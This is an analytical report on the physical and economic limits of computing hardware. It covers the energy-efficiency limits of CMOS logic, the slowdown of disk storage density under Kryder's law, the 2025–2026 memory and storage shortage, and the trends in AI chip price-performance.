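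An H100 has 80 billion transistors and a clock speed of 1.83 gigahertz. If a tenth of the transistors switch in each cycle, the chip makes about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ switches a second, or 4.6 × 10²⁶ a year. For the chip to average no more than one error a year, the chance of an error per switch, exp(−E/kT), would have to be below 1 in 4.6 × 10²⁶, so E would have to be at least 61 kT. *Predictive first-principles simulations* puts the practical floor for reliable logic at about 100 kT, or 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, which is 144 times Landauer's minimum. Neural networks tolerate some errors, so hardware for them could operate below this floor.

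Real chips use far more energy. Switching one CMOS gate takes between 100 attojoules and 100 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules), according to Ho and colleagues. That is at least 250 times the reliability floor. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) puts the energy of a modern gate at between a thousand and a million times Landauer's minimum.

A useful operation also takes many switches, and moving the data takes energy too. An H100 at full speed uses about 700 femtojoules per FP16 operation, of which the arithmetic accounts for perhaps 150. Sending one bit across a chip takes about 600 femtojoules, and reading one bit from the separate memory chips takes about 5,000. Fetching a 16-bit number from memory therefore takes over 500 times as much energy as the arithmetic done on it, so an efficient program has to use each number many times once it is on the chip.

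A chip's rated efficiency assumes that it runs at its theoretical speed, but clusters of accelerators reach only 45 to 55 percent of that speed in practice, according to *Photons = Tokens*. Sharma assumes 10¹² operations per joule for real AI work in 2026, less than half the B200's rating in FP16. A data centre also loses 20 to 33 percent of its electricity to cooling, power conversion and other overhead. Engineers can recover some of these losses, but each is a one-time gain.

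### How efficient CMOS can become

Ho and colleagues set out to estimate the limit to within a factor of ten. They counted FP4 operations, on 4-bit numbers, because these need the smallest circuits and so give the most generous bound. They then added the energy of switching transistors to the energy of charging the wires between them:

energy per operation = N × Q + N × c × L × V²

N is the number of transistors that switch in one operation, and Q is the energy of each switch. The model has one wire for each switch, so N is also the number of wires. A wire behaves like a small capacitor, with a capacitance of c per metre of its length L, and the chip charges it to voltage V.

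| Quantity | Range | What the two ends assume |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch, Q | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules | about 7 kT and about 240 kT |
| Switches per operation, N | 30 to 3,000 | a bare multiplier; a multiplier with heavy overhead |
| Wire capacitance, c | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads per metre | a tenth of today's value; today's value |
| Wire length per switch, L | 12.5 to 190 nanometres | transistors near atomic size; the industry's roadmap for 2037 |
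| Voltage, V | 0.1 to 0.6 volts | near the lowest workable level; the industry's roadmap |

The low end of N comes from counting the transistors in a 4-bit multiplier, whose 16 AND gates and 12 adders contain 368. Ho and colleagues reduced this to 300 for a circuit designed as a whole, and assumed that a tenth of them switch in any one operation. The high end allows for the control circuits that a real processor needs. An H100 has 148,000 transistors for every FP16 operation it completes per clock cycle. Even if only a third of them are used for FP16 operations, that is about ten times as many as a bare 16-bit multiplier needs.

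The wire length also comes from the H100. Ho and colleagues calculated that the chip would use 700 watts if its wires were about 240 nanometres long per switching transistor, five times the spacing between gates on a leading node. They assumed that this ratio will hold as transistors shrink, so they multiplied the smallest plausible gate spacings by five to estimate future wire lengths.

In theory, a transistor can work at 36 millivolts. But it would then carry only about four times as much current when on as when off, and the circuits needed to correct the resulting errors would use up the energy saved. In tests on real circuits, energy use was lowest at around 0.2 volts, because circuits run more slowly at lower voltages and so have more time to leak. Ho and colleagues left leakage out of the final sum after estimating that it would stay far smaller than the other two uses of energy.

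They then ran a simulation that repeatedly drew each quantity at random from its range and added up the two costs. The draws were uniform on a logarithmic scale, so N was as likely to fall between 30 and 300 as between 300 and 3,000. Since nobody knows how the quantities depend on one another, the simulation also let them rise and fall together or in opposite directions, which widened the spread of results.

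The central estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FP4 operations per joule, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 5 either way. With every quantity at the middle of its range, the switches would use 52 attojoules per operation and the wires 55, which gives 9.3 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. The central estimate, which comes from simulation, is about half that because one large term is enough to make the total energy per operation large.

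To compare this limit with a real chip, Ho and colleagues converted it to FP16. The circuit for a multiplication grows with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit operation should take 16 times the energy of a 4-bit one. This lowers the limit to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FP16 operations per joule. The H100 performs 1.4 × 10¹² per joule, so efficiency could improve about 207-fold before reaching the limit.

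The wires are the weakest part of the estimate. Their energy use depends on the square of the voltage, so the range from 0.1 to 0.6 volts alone changes it 36-fold, and voltage stopped improving two decades ago. The capacitance of a metre of wire has also barely changed in 15 years of industry roadmaps. If the voltage, wire capacitance and wire length only reach what the industry's roadmap projects for 2037, and N stays at 300, the limit drops to about 11 times the H100. The 207-fold estimate therefore relies on improvements that the industry had not planned when Ho and colleagues wrote.

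Katti and colleagues are even more pessimistic. They put the floor for CMOS at around 100 femtojoules per operation, citing Ho and colleagues among their sources. But the central estimate of Ho and colleagues works out to 0.2 femtojoules for an FP4 operation and 3.4 for an FP16 one. A floor of 100 femtojoules doesn't follow from the Ho model, and it would be close to the energy FP16 arithmetic already uses.

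The limit applies only to CMOS as it works today. Ho and colleagues assumed digital circuits that represent bits with electric charge, keep memory separate from logic and turn nearly all the energy of each switch into heat. The limit therefore doesn't cover light-based connections, carbon nanotubes, reversible logic or computing inside the memory. Katti and colleagues favour computing inside the memory because it would avoid much of the data movement. They say such chips still have components that vary and drift, and they expect the first uses in robots and sensors, not in data centres.

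The human brain gives some idea of how efficiently a different design can compute. Sharma estimates that it performs between 5 × 10¹³ and 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, depending on what counts as an operation. The central estimate for CMOS is close to the top of that range.

### When chips would reach the limit

A 207-fold gain is log₂ 207 = 7.7 doublings. Ho and colleagues cite a doubling time of 2.7 years for the efficiency of graphics processors in FP32, the 32-bit format, and Prieto and colleagues found 2.29 years for supercomputers. Counting from the H100's release in 2022,

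7.7 × 2.29 = 17.6 years and 7.7 × 2.7 = 20.8 years

so chips would reach the limit between 2040 and 2043. One standard deviation in the estimate is a factor of 5, or 2.3 doublings, which moves the date by 5 to 6 years either way. The whole span then runs from about 2034 to 2049. Under the industry's roadmap, with its 11-fold limit, the date would be around 2030. Progress would probably slow down well before the limit, because the easiest improvements come first, so these dates are best read as the earliest at which efficiency could run out at a steady pace.

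Accelerators have achieved little of the 207-fold gain so far. The last row below combines Nvidia's rating for Rubin, 4 × 10¹⁵ FP16 operations per second, with Sharma's range for its power use.

| Accelerator | FP16 operations per joule | Gain left before the limit | Doublings left |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (2022) | 1.4 trillion | 207-fold | 7.7 |
| B200 (2024) | 2.25 trillion | 131-fold | 7.0 |
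| Rubin (2026) | 1.7 to 2.2 trillion | 132- to 169-fold | 7.0 to 7.4 |

The B200 brought 0.7 of a doubling in computation per unit of energy, and Rubin added no further gain in FP16. Four years at the usual pace should have brought 1.5 to 1.7 doublings.

Rubin does better with shorter numbers, which Nvidia now designs for. In 8-bit arithmetic it performs 7.6 to 9.7 trillion operations per joule, compared with about 2.8 trillion on the H100. Efficiency therefore rose 2.7 to 3.4 times in four years, doubling every 2.2 to 2.8 years, so Koomey's slower rate still holds for 8-bit arithmetic. In 4-bit arithmetic Rubin performs 15 to 19 trillion operations per joule at its rated speed for training, 240 to 310 times below the limit. The gap is wider than in 16-bit arithmetic because Rubin's 4-bit operations are only about 9 times as efficient as its 16-bit ones, while the conversion by Ho and colleagues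 assumes a factor of 16.

Rubin therefore has between 7 and 8.3 doublings left in every format. Counting from 2026, these would run out between 2042 and 2048 at the same rates, a few years later than the estimate that starts from the H100.

Sharma points out that Rubin's efficiency gains appear mainly in whole racks, where faster memory and tighter links between chips cut the energy spent on moving data. Single-chip ratings don't include these gains. The CMOS estimate also leaves out the energy used to read from separate memory chips, so a real system would stop improving short of the estimated 207-fold gain.

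The limit also affects the price of computing. Ho and colleagues calculated that an H100 running for five years at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour uses about $3,000 of electricity, a tenth of what the chip cost in 2023, so electricity has mattered less than hardware. But if chips kept getting cheaper while efficiency stood still, electricity would become most of the cost. Even if the hardware were free, a dollar of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour would pay for about 5 × 10¹⁹ FP16 operations on an H100 and about 10²² at the CMOS limit. The total amount of computing would then depend on how much power the world was willing to use for it.

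## Kryder's law: the density and price of data storage

Data centres have to store data as well as process it, and storage no longer gets cheaper at its old pace. Disk density grew about 40 percent a year for half a century but only 8.5 percent a year from 2012 to 2025, so it now takes eight and a half years to double instead of two. Recently, prices have risen. In *Hard Drive pricing has gotten bad*, Kretzschmar (2026) found that the 20 TB disk he bought for $250 in November 2024 cost $550 two years later. Slow density growth explains why disks had stopped getting much cheaper, but a shortage caused most of that price increase.

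### A law without a formula

The law takes its name from "Kryder's Law", a 2005 Scientific American article by Chip Walter about Mark Kryder, then chief technology officer of the disk maker Seagate. Walter gave no formula, but reported that storage density had risen 50-million-fold since the first disk drive of 1956 and that Gordon Moore had called the recent pace "flabbergasting". That drive stored 5 megabytes on 50 disks, each two feet across, according to Kryder (2006) in *Seventy Years of Disk Drives*.

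Others have stated the law with different rates. Network Computing's *Storage Density & Kryder's Law* (2008) gives it as a thousandfold rise every 10.5 years, or a doubling every 13 months, and adds that the industry had not come close to that rate. Walter's own figures for 1990 to 2005 imply a doubling every 18 months. The Register (2014) states the law as a little more than a doubling every two years.

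Actual growth in density came in bursts. *Researchers Explore Alternatives for Future Data Storage* (APS News, 1995) reported growth of about 60 percent a year in the early 1990s. According to *Magnetic Recording Media* (2011), a paper in a journal of the disk manufacturer Fuji Electric, density later stagnated just above 100 billion bits per square inch, then grew about 40 percent a year once drive makers adopted a new method, perpendicular recording.

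### The forecast for 2020

Kryder and Kim (2009), in *After Hard Drives*, asked whether any newer kind of memory could replace the disk by 2020. They assumed that disk density would keep growing about 40 percent a year. A drive with two 2.5-inch disks would then store about 40 TB in 2020 and cost about $40, or a dollar per terabyte. A news report on the study, *What Comes After Hard Drives?* (2009), gives the capacity as more than 14 TB for the same price. The lower figure probably comes from starting with a 500 GB drive, typical in 2009, and applying 40 percent annual growth for ten years, which gives 14.5 TB.

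Disks fell far short of both figures. The largest 2.5-inch drives on sale in 2020 held about 1 TB per disk, so a two-disk drive held 2 TB. In October 2020 Kretzschmar paid $14.58 per terabyte for a 12 TB drive. At that price, $40 buys 2.7 TB. Drives of 40 TB reached customers in 2026, but Western Digital's needs eleven of the larger 3.5-inch disks.

Density was already clearly behind the forecast in 2014, when The Register reported that 2.5-inch disks held 500 to 667 GB each. To reach the forecast 20 TB per disk, density would have had to grow about 85 percent a year for six years. David Rosenthal, an engineer who works on preserving digital records, calculated on DSHR's Blog (2016) that disk storage in 2014 cost more than seven times what it would have cost had the old trend continued from 2010. Floods in Thailand damaged disk factories in 2011, but Rosenthal points out that the slowdown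 began before the floods and that the gap was still there two and a half years after them.

Kryder and Kim correctly concluded that rivals would struggle to beat disks on cost per terabyte in 2020, when disks were still much cheaper than flash, the chips inside solid-state drives. They also expected flash to stop scaling before 2020, but it continued because manufacturers began stacking memory cells on top of one another. In 2005 Kryder had predicted that the average American would soon own 10 to 20 disk drives, inside phones, cameras and music players, but those devices came to use flash instead.

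### Why magnetic bits resist shrinking

A disk drive records data in a thin magnetic film made up of tiny grains that each act as a small magnet. A head flying just above the film magnetises a patch of grains in one direction for a 1 and in the other for a 0. Each patch contains several grains, as Deng explains in a survey. The edges of a patch are ragged because they follow the grain boundaries, and the signal gets noisier as the number of grains per patch falls.

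At the highest density sold in 2025, 2,130 billion bits per square inch, one bit occupies about 300 square nanometres. That area fits fewer than five grains 8 nanometres wide, but twelve grains 5 nanometres wide, so designers want smaller grains.

Small grains forget, however. A grain stays magnetised in one direction because it would need energy to swing round to the other, and that energy is proportional to the grain's volume. Heat supplies random kicks, and the average time before one of them flips the grain is

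t = t₀ × exp(K × V / kT)

where V is the volume, K the material's magnetic hardness (the energy barrier per unit of volume), kT the thermal energy that also appears in Landauer's limit, and t₀ about a billionth of a second. If the barrier KV is 60 times kT, a grain keeps its direction for 3.6 billion years on average. Shrink its width from 8 to 5 nanometres and leave its height and material alone, and the volume falls to 39 percent. The barrier is then 23 kT and the grain lasts about 15 seconds. Fischetti, describing this limit in Scientific American, noted that designers had seen it coming for years.

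Designers can restore the barrier by using a magnetically harder material, which for the 5-nanometre grain would need a K 2.6 times higher. But the field needed to write the material rises roughly in proportion to K, and write heads are already near their maximum field. The tip of a head is made of an iron-cobalt alloy that can't carry much more than 2.4 tesla.

A clean signal requires small grains, but small grains lose their magnetisation to heat unless the material is magnetically hard, and a hard material can't be written. Engineers call this the trilemma of magnetic recording. Perpendicular recording, which Seagate was about to introduce in 2005, eased the problem by magnetising the grains up and down instead of along the surface. This one-time change allows stronger write fields.

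### Writing with heat

Heat-assisted magnetic recording (HAMR) avoids the conflict by making the material magnetically hard in storage and soft during writing. The disk's iron-platinum film is hard enough to keep very small grains stable at room temperature. A laser in the head heats a spot to about 450 °C, according to AnandTech's *Seagate*, and near that temperature the alloy's magnetic hardness almost disappears, so an ordinary write field can set the grains' magnetic direction. As the spot moves away from the laser, it cools and becomes hard again, which keeps the new bit in place.

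Heating such a small spot is difficult. The laser's light has a wavelength of 810 nanometres, and no lens can focus it to the width of a track, which is only about 51 nanometres on a disk with a trillion bits per square inch. The head therefore carries a near-field transducer, a tiny metal antenna that concentrates the light into a spot a few tens of nanometres across. The transducer has to last for years while working within nanometres of a surface at 450 °C.

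Tom's Hardware's *High-capacity HDD roadmap* attributes the delays between 2020 and 2023 to poor manufacturing yields and to problems with the reliability of the transducer and the durability of iron-platinum under repeated heating. HAMR also needs glass disks, because aluminium may deform.

From around 2016, Seagate repeatedly promised volume production of HAMR drives for the following year. It planned to ship 20 TB HAMR drives around 2020 and delivered its first commercial HAMR drives in early 2024. DSHR's Blog's *Hard Disk Unexpectedly Not Dead* (2025) counts 23 years from Seagate's demonstration to deployment, while a later post gives 14 years from a laboratory demonstration to shipment in quantity. The two figures probably start from different demonstrations. Laboratories first showed a density like that of today's disks in 2012, and the basic idea is about a decade older.

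Seagate's competitors postponed the switch. Western Digital and Toshiba kept the older cobalt-platinum alloy and assisted the write field with an electric current or microwaves. All three makers also offer shingled drives, in which each track partly overlaps the last. This works because a head can read a narrower track than it can write. But changing one track means rewriting its neighbours, and overlapping is another one-time gain in density.

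HAMR raises the density limit but does not remove it. Seagate listed the remaining obstacles in slides for a Library of Congress meeting in March 2026. As iron-platinum grains get smaller, they lose some of their magnetisation and hardness, and the temperatures at which they soften vary more, so neighbouring grains respond differently to the same heat. The head must also fly closer to the disk, which requires smoother surfaces and a thinner film of lubricant, and smaller sensors pick up more thermal noise.

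### Disk, flash and tape since 2012

*Data Storage Trends* (Lauhoff and Shahidi, 2026) has the best long-run figures. Lauhoff and Shahidi work for IBM, which sells tape storage, but they take their data from public sources. They calculate the price of disks and flash by dividing the industry's revenue by the bits it shipped, and measure density by the densest product on sale.

| 2012 to 2025 | Disk | Flash | Tape |
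|---|---|---|---|
| Density, change per year | +8.5% | +31% | +19% |
| Density, change over 13 years | 2.9-fold | 33-fold | 9.6-fold |
| Price per terabyte, change per year | −13% | −17% | −14% |
| Price per terabyte, fall over 13 years | 6.1-fold | 11-fold | 7.1-fold |
| Price per terabyte in 2025 | $15 | about $70 | $2 |

At the 40 percent a year that Kryder and Kim assumed, disk density would have grown

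1.40¹³ = 79-fold, compared with 1.085¹³ = 2.9-fold

so the densest disk of 2025 held about a twenty-seventh of what the old trend would have given. The choice of years and of fitting method matters a little. One of Lauhoff and Shahidi's charts marks the trend as about 11 percent, and Rosenthal also reads it that way for the period since 2010, but even this yields only a 3.9-fold gain over 13 years.

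Disk prices per terabyte fell twice as far as the increase in density can explain. Part of the difference probably comes from putting more disks in each drive, which spreads the cost of the motor, case and electronics over more terabytes. Buyers also moved from small laptop drives to very large data-centre drives, which cost less per terabyte. That shift lowers the average price when it is calculated as total revenue divided by total bits. Neither trend can continue indefinitely, because a drive has limited room for disks and laptop drives have nearly vanished.

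Flash shows the opposite pattern, with density up 33-fold and price down only 11-fold. Most of the density gain came from stacking cells vertically and storing several bits in each cell. Manufacturers must deposit and etch every added layer, so a wafer with more layers costs more to make. DSHR's Blog's *Library of Congress Storage Architecture Meeting 2026* (2026) warns that the industry will eventually reach the limits of both methods.

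The price gap between flash and disk is narrowing slowly. Flash cost nearly ten times as much per gigabyte as disk in 2009 and about 4.7 times as much in 2025. If both prices kept falling at their 2012–2025 rates, flash would match disk in about 33 years. Tape is cheaper than either, but it is suitable mainly for archives because a machine must load a cartridge and wind it to the right place before reading the data. Lauhoff and Shahidi expect no viable alternative to the three within ten years. Storing data in DNA, the most publicised candidate, is more than ten million times too expensive even on an optimistic estimate, according to Rosenthal.

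### Working memory stopped getting cheaper first

A running program keeps its data in DRAM, which is much faster than disk or flash and far more expensive. According to Dayo and colleagues, DRAM's cost per byte has been flat for over a decade, and the industry has no plan that would reduce it much in the next five years. DRAM prices also levelled off after 2011 in the Korean data that Flamm used.

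A DRAM cell has one transistor and one capacitor, which stores a bit as electric charge. The capacitor must hold enough charge for the chip to detect, so as the cell's footprint shrinks, chipmakers have to make the capacitor taller and thinner. Etching the deep, narrow holes this requires is slow and expensive. The transistor must also leak almost no current, or the charge drains away before the chip can refresh it, and preventing leakage requires a transistor with a more complicated shape. Newer processes still make the cells smaller, but Dayo and colleagues say each cell costs as much to make as before, so the cost of a memory rises in proportion to its size.

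Chipmakers hope to stack DRAM cells in layers, as they did with flash, but nobody yet knows what that would cost. The experience with flash is more encouraging about density than about price.

As a result, memory has become the largest cost in many servers. Its bandwidth, the rate at which data can reach the processor, also limits AI chips.

### The shortage of 2025 and 2026

AI companies began to exhaust the supply of storage in 2025. They keep training data, logs, earlier versions of models and model output, and storing all of it on flash would be too expensive. By September 2025 customers were waiting more than a year for high-capacity disks. In January 2026 Western Digital's chief executive said the company had firm orders from its seven largest customers, according to IT Brew's *What an IT pro can do during the storage supply apocalypse* (2026). By then, Western Digital and Seagate had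 sold nearly all of their 2026 output.

DRAM became scarce for a related reason. AI accelerators use high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of DRAM dies mounted next to the processor. These stacks are very profitable and compete with ordinary DRAM for the same wafers. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports a forecast by the market researcher TrendForce that the newest type will sell for $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, or $24,000 to $44,000 per terabyte. The US-funded research project StoreHub (2026) found that two of the main DRAM makers, SK Hynix and Micron, had sold their entire 2026 output.

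| Product | Earlier price per terabyte | Later price per terabyte | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server DRAM | $4,100 (third quarter 2025) | $14,400 (first quarter 2026) | 3.5-fold |
| Flash for data centres | about $115 (mid-2025) | about $500 (mid-2026) | 4.3-fold |
| Disks, Western Digital's average | $13.80 (third quarter 2025) | $17.70 (third quarter 2026) | 1.3-fold |
| A 20 TB external disk in a shop | $12.50 (November 2024) | $27.50 (November 2026) | 2.2-fold |

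The first two rows come from StoreHub. Its flash figures are rough, since it says elsewhere in the same report that prices only about tripled. For disks, StoreHub gives only a minimum price, which rose from $6 to $15 per terabyte in the year to mid-2026. The $6 minimum is well below the average Western Digital earned per terabyte in 2025. The third row is Western Digital's revenue divided by the capacity it shipped, using figures from ServerNews' *Western Digital увеличила квартальную выручку и прибыль в полтора раза*.

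Small buyers have done worst, as the last row suggests. Large cloud companies sign contracts years ahead, and everyone else competes for what is left. Shanklin (2026), in *The rise in drive prices is being driven by AI*, reported in September that both disks and solid-state drives had doubled in price. According to his receipts, Kretzschmar paid $18 per terabyte in 2018, so disks in shops now cost about 50 percent more than they did eight years ago. StoreHub estimates that American universities with fixed equipment budgets lost 40 to 60 percent of their buying power for high-memory machines between winning a grant and spending it.

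Memory prices were still rising at the end of 2026. TrendForce expected DRAM contract prices to rise 10 to 15 percent in the fourth quarter and flash prices 15 to 20 percent, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026). TrendForce forecasts steadily smaller quarterly increases for 2027, but together they would still add 8 to 31 percent to the price of DRAM. The shortage could continue even as price increases slow. Industry sources told Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, they expect the leading makers to cut DRAM supply by 30 to 50 percent for two or three quarters.

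TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that DRAM and flash will take 47 percent of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027, while total spending grows by half. If total spending in 2026 is 100, memory would rise from 47 to 102, and everything else, including processors, buildings and power equipment, would fall from 53 to 48. Such a fall is hard to reconcile with TSMC's plans to expand, so the 2027 share looks too high. Even at the 2026 share, nearly half of the spending goes to memory, which does no arithmetic.

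### How much of the price is scarcity

Western Digital's gross margin provides a rough estimate of its production cost per terabyte. The margin was 58.1 percent in the quarter to early October 2026, up from 43.9 percent a year earlier, according to ABC Money's *Western Digital earnings beat fails to stop share slide* (2026). Over that year its price per terabyte rose by 28 percent, from $13.80 to $17.70. Together, these figures imply that its production cost fell by nearly 5 percent, from about $7.75 to about $7.40 per terabyte, so the whole price increase went into margin. Seagate's gross margin rose similarly, from 39.4 to 57.3 percent, according to IT之家's *希捷 2027 财年第一财季归母净利润 17.61 亿美元，同比增长 220.77%* (2026).

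A technical limit would stop production costs from falling but would not necessarily raise margins. This happened to DRAM in the decade before 2025, when its price stayed flat because each cell cost as much to make as in the previous generation. Scarcity then raised the price to $14,400. New factories can reverse that increase, but they can't remove the limit that kept production costs flat.

For disks the two are harder to separate, because slow density growth helped cause the shortage. When density grew 40 percent a year, a factory could supply 40 percent more storage each year without making more disks. Seagate's chief commercial officer, Ban-Seng Teh, says demand for storage is growing in the mid-20s percent a year, compared with the less than 20 percent his team expected five years ago (Tom's Hardware, *Seagate CCO says storage price hikes are ‘the new normal’*). Density growth of 40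 percent would have more than met that demand. At 8.5 percent, manufacturers have to produce about 15 percent more disk surface each year to keep up.

Hard drive makers have been slow to invest in more production capacity. Western Digital's capital spending in the quarter to early July was $108 million, or 3 percent of its revenue, according to MarketBeat's *Western Digital Q4 Earnings Call Highlights*. That caution is understandable after the industry's many gluts, and for now it is very profitable. Investors seem to regard the high prices as temporary. Boursorama's *Western Digital : des bénéfices qui explosent, mais Wall Street reste de marbre* reports that news of Toshiba's plans to expand production revived fears that prices would fall.

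### The road to 100 TB

Disk makers argue that density growth is about to speed up again. Seagate finally has HAMR working and can now release larger drives fairly quickly. The other two makers plan to follow.

| Maker | Largest drives in 2026 | Next steps | About 100 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate | 44 TB | 50 TB in 2028, 60 TB by 2029–30, over 80 TB in 2031 | early 2030s |
| Western Digital | 40 TB | 60 TB in 2028 or 2029 | 2029–30 |
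| Toshiba | 28 TB, with 30 to 34 TB in testing | about 40 TB around 2027 | no date |

Seagate plans to go from 44 TB to 80 TB in five years, or about 13 percent a year. Western Digital's plan implies 26 to 36 percent a year, but some of that comes from putting 14 disks in a drive instead of 11. Its growth per disk is 18 to 25 percent a year. Seagate's schedule is slower, which is a little odd because it has the most experience with HAMR. Seagate's rate is probably the better guide, and would shorten the doubling time for density from eight and a half years to five or six.

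The industry has missed a similar forecast before. AIwire's *Storage Roadmap Sees 100 TB Drives by ’25* (2014) reported that the industry's research consortium forecast growth of 30 percent a year and 100 TB drives by 2025. That roadmap required a density of 10 trillion bits per square inch, but the best disk of 2025 had 2.1 trillion. As of 2026, 100 TB drives are still about four or five years away.

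Rosenthal accepts that HAMR will speed up density growth somewhat, since new technologies tend to improve fastest at the start. He thinks Seagate can solve the problems on its list, though this may take longer than the company projects. Some ideas for going beyond 10 TB per disk, such as recording three or more magnetic states in each spot or arranging the grains in a regular pattern, are still laboratory research.

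Larger drives will lower production costs before they lower prices. Western Digital began shipping its 40 TB drives in the second quarter of 2026 and expects them to make up more than half of its data-centre capacity by early 2027. It also expects its gross margin to reach about 60.5 percent in the last quarter of 2026, and it is discussing supply contracts that run as far as 2031.

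## Computing per dollar: from early machines to AI chips

Storage stopped getting cheaper, but up to the end of 2025 the peak computing per dollar of AI hardware grew 40 to 50 percent a year. It doubled about every two years, even though transistors had stopped getting cheaper. Designers achieved most of this gain by specializing chips for AI arithmetic, and they can make most of those changes only once.

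### The fall began before the integrated circuit

Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, estimated the cost of a standard calculation from 1850 to 2006, including the cost of buying and running the machine. He collected prices and speeds for 253 devices and set the speed of a person working by hand to 1. He measured speed by addition time for mechanical calculators, by formulas that combine arithmetic speed with memory for early electronic computers, and by standard software tests for recent ones.

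A million calculations by hand took 278 hours and cost about $500 in 2006 dollars. By 2006 the same work cost 7 trillion times less. Hardly any of that fall happened before the Second World War. As late as 1946, a Japanese abacus champion beat the US Army's best electric calculator operator in Japan in four contests out of five.

| Machines compared | Fall in cost per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
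| Late 19th century to 1900–39 | 1% | 63 years |
| 1900–39 to 1940s | 5% | 13 years |
| 1940s to 1950s | 32% | 1.8 years |
| 1950s to 1960s | 35% | 1.6 years |
| 1960s to 1970s | 27% | 2.2 years |
| 1970s to 1980s | 25% | 2.4 years |
| 1980s to 1990s | 52% | 0.9 years |
| 1990s to 2000–06 | 45% | 1.1 years |

Nordhaus dates the break in the trend to 1944, though neighbouring years fit almost as well. The price of computing had therefore been falling steeply for some 15 years, on vacuum-tube machines, when engineers invented the integrated circuit around 1959. It fell faster in those years than in the 1970s, when chips were replacing separate transistors. The figures for years before 1945 are rough, since estimates for the same machine can differ threefold, but errors of that size are too small to obscure a change from 5 percent a year to 32 percent.

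In *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, Coyle and Hampton (2023) extended earlier work to include new types of chip and cloud computing. They found that the cost of computation kept falling rapidly, but more slowly since the mid-2010s.

### Measuring AI chips

In 2022 Epoch AI fitted a trend to 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021. It divided each model's FP32 speed by its price and counted each model once, regardless of sales. Performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.24 to 2.72. The processors that AI researchers used improved faster, doubling every 2.07 years, but Epoch AI thought this was partly because researchers had moved to better chips.

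Epoch AI's 2026 estimate covers 24 AI chips and weights each by its sales. Price-performance doubled every 1.7 years from 2023 to 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 1.4 to 2.3 years. It rose only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Because the growth came in one burst, this three-year record is a weak basis for a long forecast.

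A chip's measured performance also depends on the number format. Epoch AI multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each operand, so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long gets the same score. But Nvidia's B300, the chip in the GB300, is 3.1 times as fast in 4-bit arithmetic as in 8-bit, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues. Its 4-bit score is therefore 56 percent higher than its 8-bit score, and Epoch AI's statement that a GB300 has roughly 200 times the performance of the 2016 P100 fits only the 4-bit score.

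Scoring the GB300 in 8-bit instead of 4-bit arithmetic lowers its performance per dollar from 2.33 times the H100's to about 1.5 times. It also lowers the average for the last quarter of 2025 from 2.3 to 1.9, and estimated growth from the first quarter of 2023 to the last quarter of 2025 from 40 percent a year to 30 percent. Neither score is wrong, because buyers who run their models in 4-bit numbers do get the extra speed.

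Del Sozzo and colleagues fitted trends to 102 Nvidia data-centre chips released from 2007 to 2025, treating each number format separately and using launch prices in current dollars. FP16 speed doubled every 1.43 years and FP32 speed every 1.67 years. Memory size and bandwidth doubled every 3.3 to 3.4 years, prices every 5 years and rated power every 15 years.

Price and power rose much faster for the best chip of each year, with price doubling every 3.4 years and power every 8.5 years. The average for power is low because 60 of the 102 models draw between 200 and 300 watts, close to the most that a standard expansion card can receive. The price data are the weakest part of the study. Nvidia seldom publishes prices, so Del Sozzo and colleagues had to leave about a third of the chips out of the calculations per dollar.

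| What a dollar buys | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 speed, graphics processors (Epoch AI, 2022) | 2006–2021 | 33% | 2.5 years |
| FP32 speed, Nvidia data-centre chips | 2007–2025 | 31% | 2.5 years |
| FP16 speed, Nvidia data-centre chips | 2007–2025 | 41% | 2.0 years |
| Bit-operations, weighted by sales (Epoch AI, 2026) | 2023–2025 | 49% | 1.7 years |
| Memory size, Nvidia data-centre chips | 2007–2025 | 9% | 8.0 years |
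| Memory bandwidth, Nvidia data-centre chips | 2007–2025 | 8% | 9.2 years |

The estimates for AI arithmetic are closer than they look. Without an inflation adjustment, Epoch AI's figure falls from 49 to 45 percent a year, compared with 41 percent for FP16. Two years is a reasonable doubling time for the period up to 2025.

### Why computing got cheaper when transistors did not

Price-performance is the product of three factors:

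performance per dollar = performance per transistor × transistors per dollar of production cost × (production cost / price)

Smaller transistors help mainly with the middle factor, and logic dies are a small part of what an AI chip costs. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* puts the chip's two large logic dies at $900. Advanced packaging costs $1,100, and packaging failures, which ruin good dies and memory, add about $1,000. Nvidia sells the chip for $30,000 to $40,000.

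If each transistor cost 22 percent more, as press estimates imply for TSMC's A14 process, the B200's logic would cost about $200 more, well under 1 percent of the chip's selling price. A stall in cost per transistor therefore takes years to show up in price-performance, as long as designers can get more computation from each transistor.

### What Huang's law consists of

Huang's law is the claim that AI chips improve much faster than Moore's law would suggest. IEEE Spectrum named it after Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026. Huang originally claimed a 25-fold improvement every five years, or a doubling every 1.1 years. By 2024 he was claiming a thousandfold gain in eight years, or a doubling every 0.8 years.

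That version compares the P100's speed in 16-bit arithmetic with the B200's in 4-bit arithmetic and assumes that the B200 can skip multiplications by zero. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that number formats can't keep getting shorter, so the trend overstates past progress and can't predict future progress.

In *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, Nvidia's chief scientist Dally (2024) attributed a 5,000-fold rise in chip speed between 2012 and 2024 to five causes.

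| Cause | Factor | Doublings | Repeatable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter numbers, from 32 bits to 4 | 32 | 5.0 | Mostly one-time |
| Instructions that do more work | 12.5 | 3.6 | One-time |
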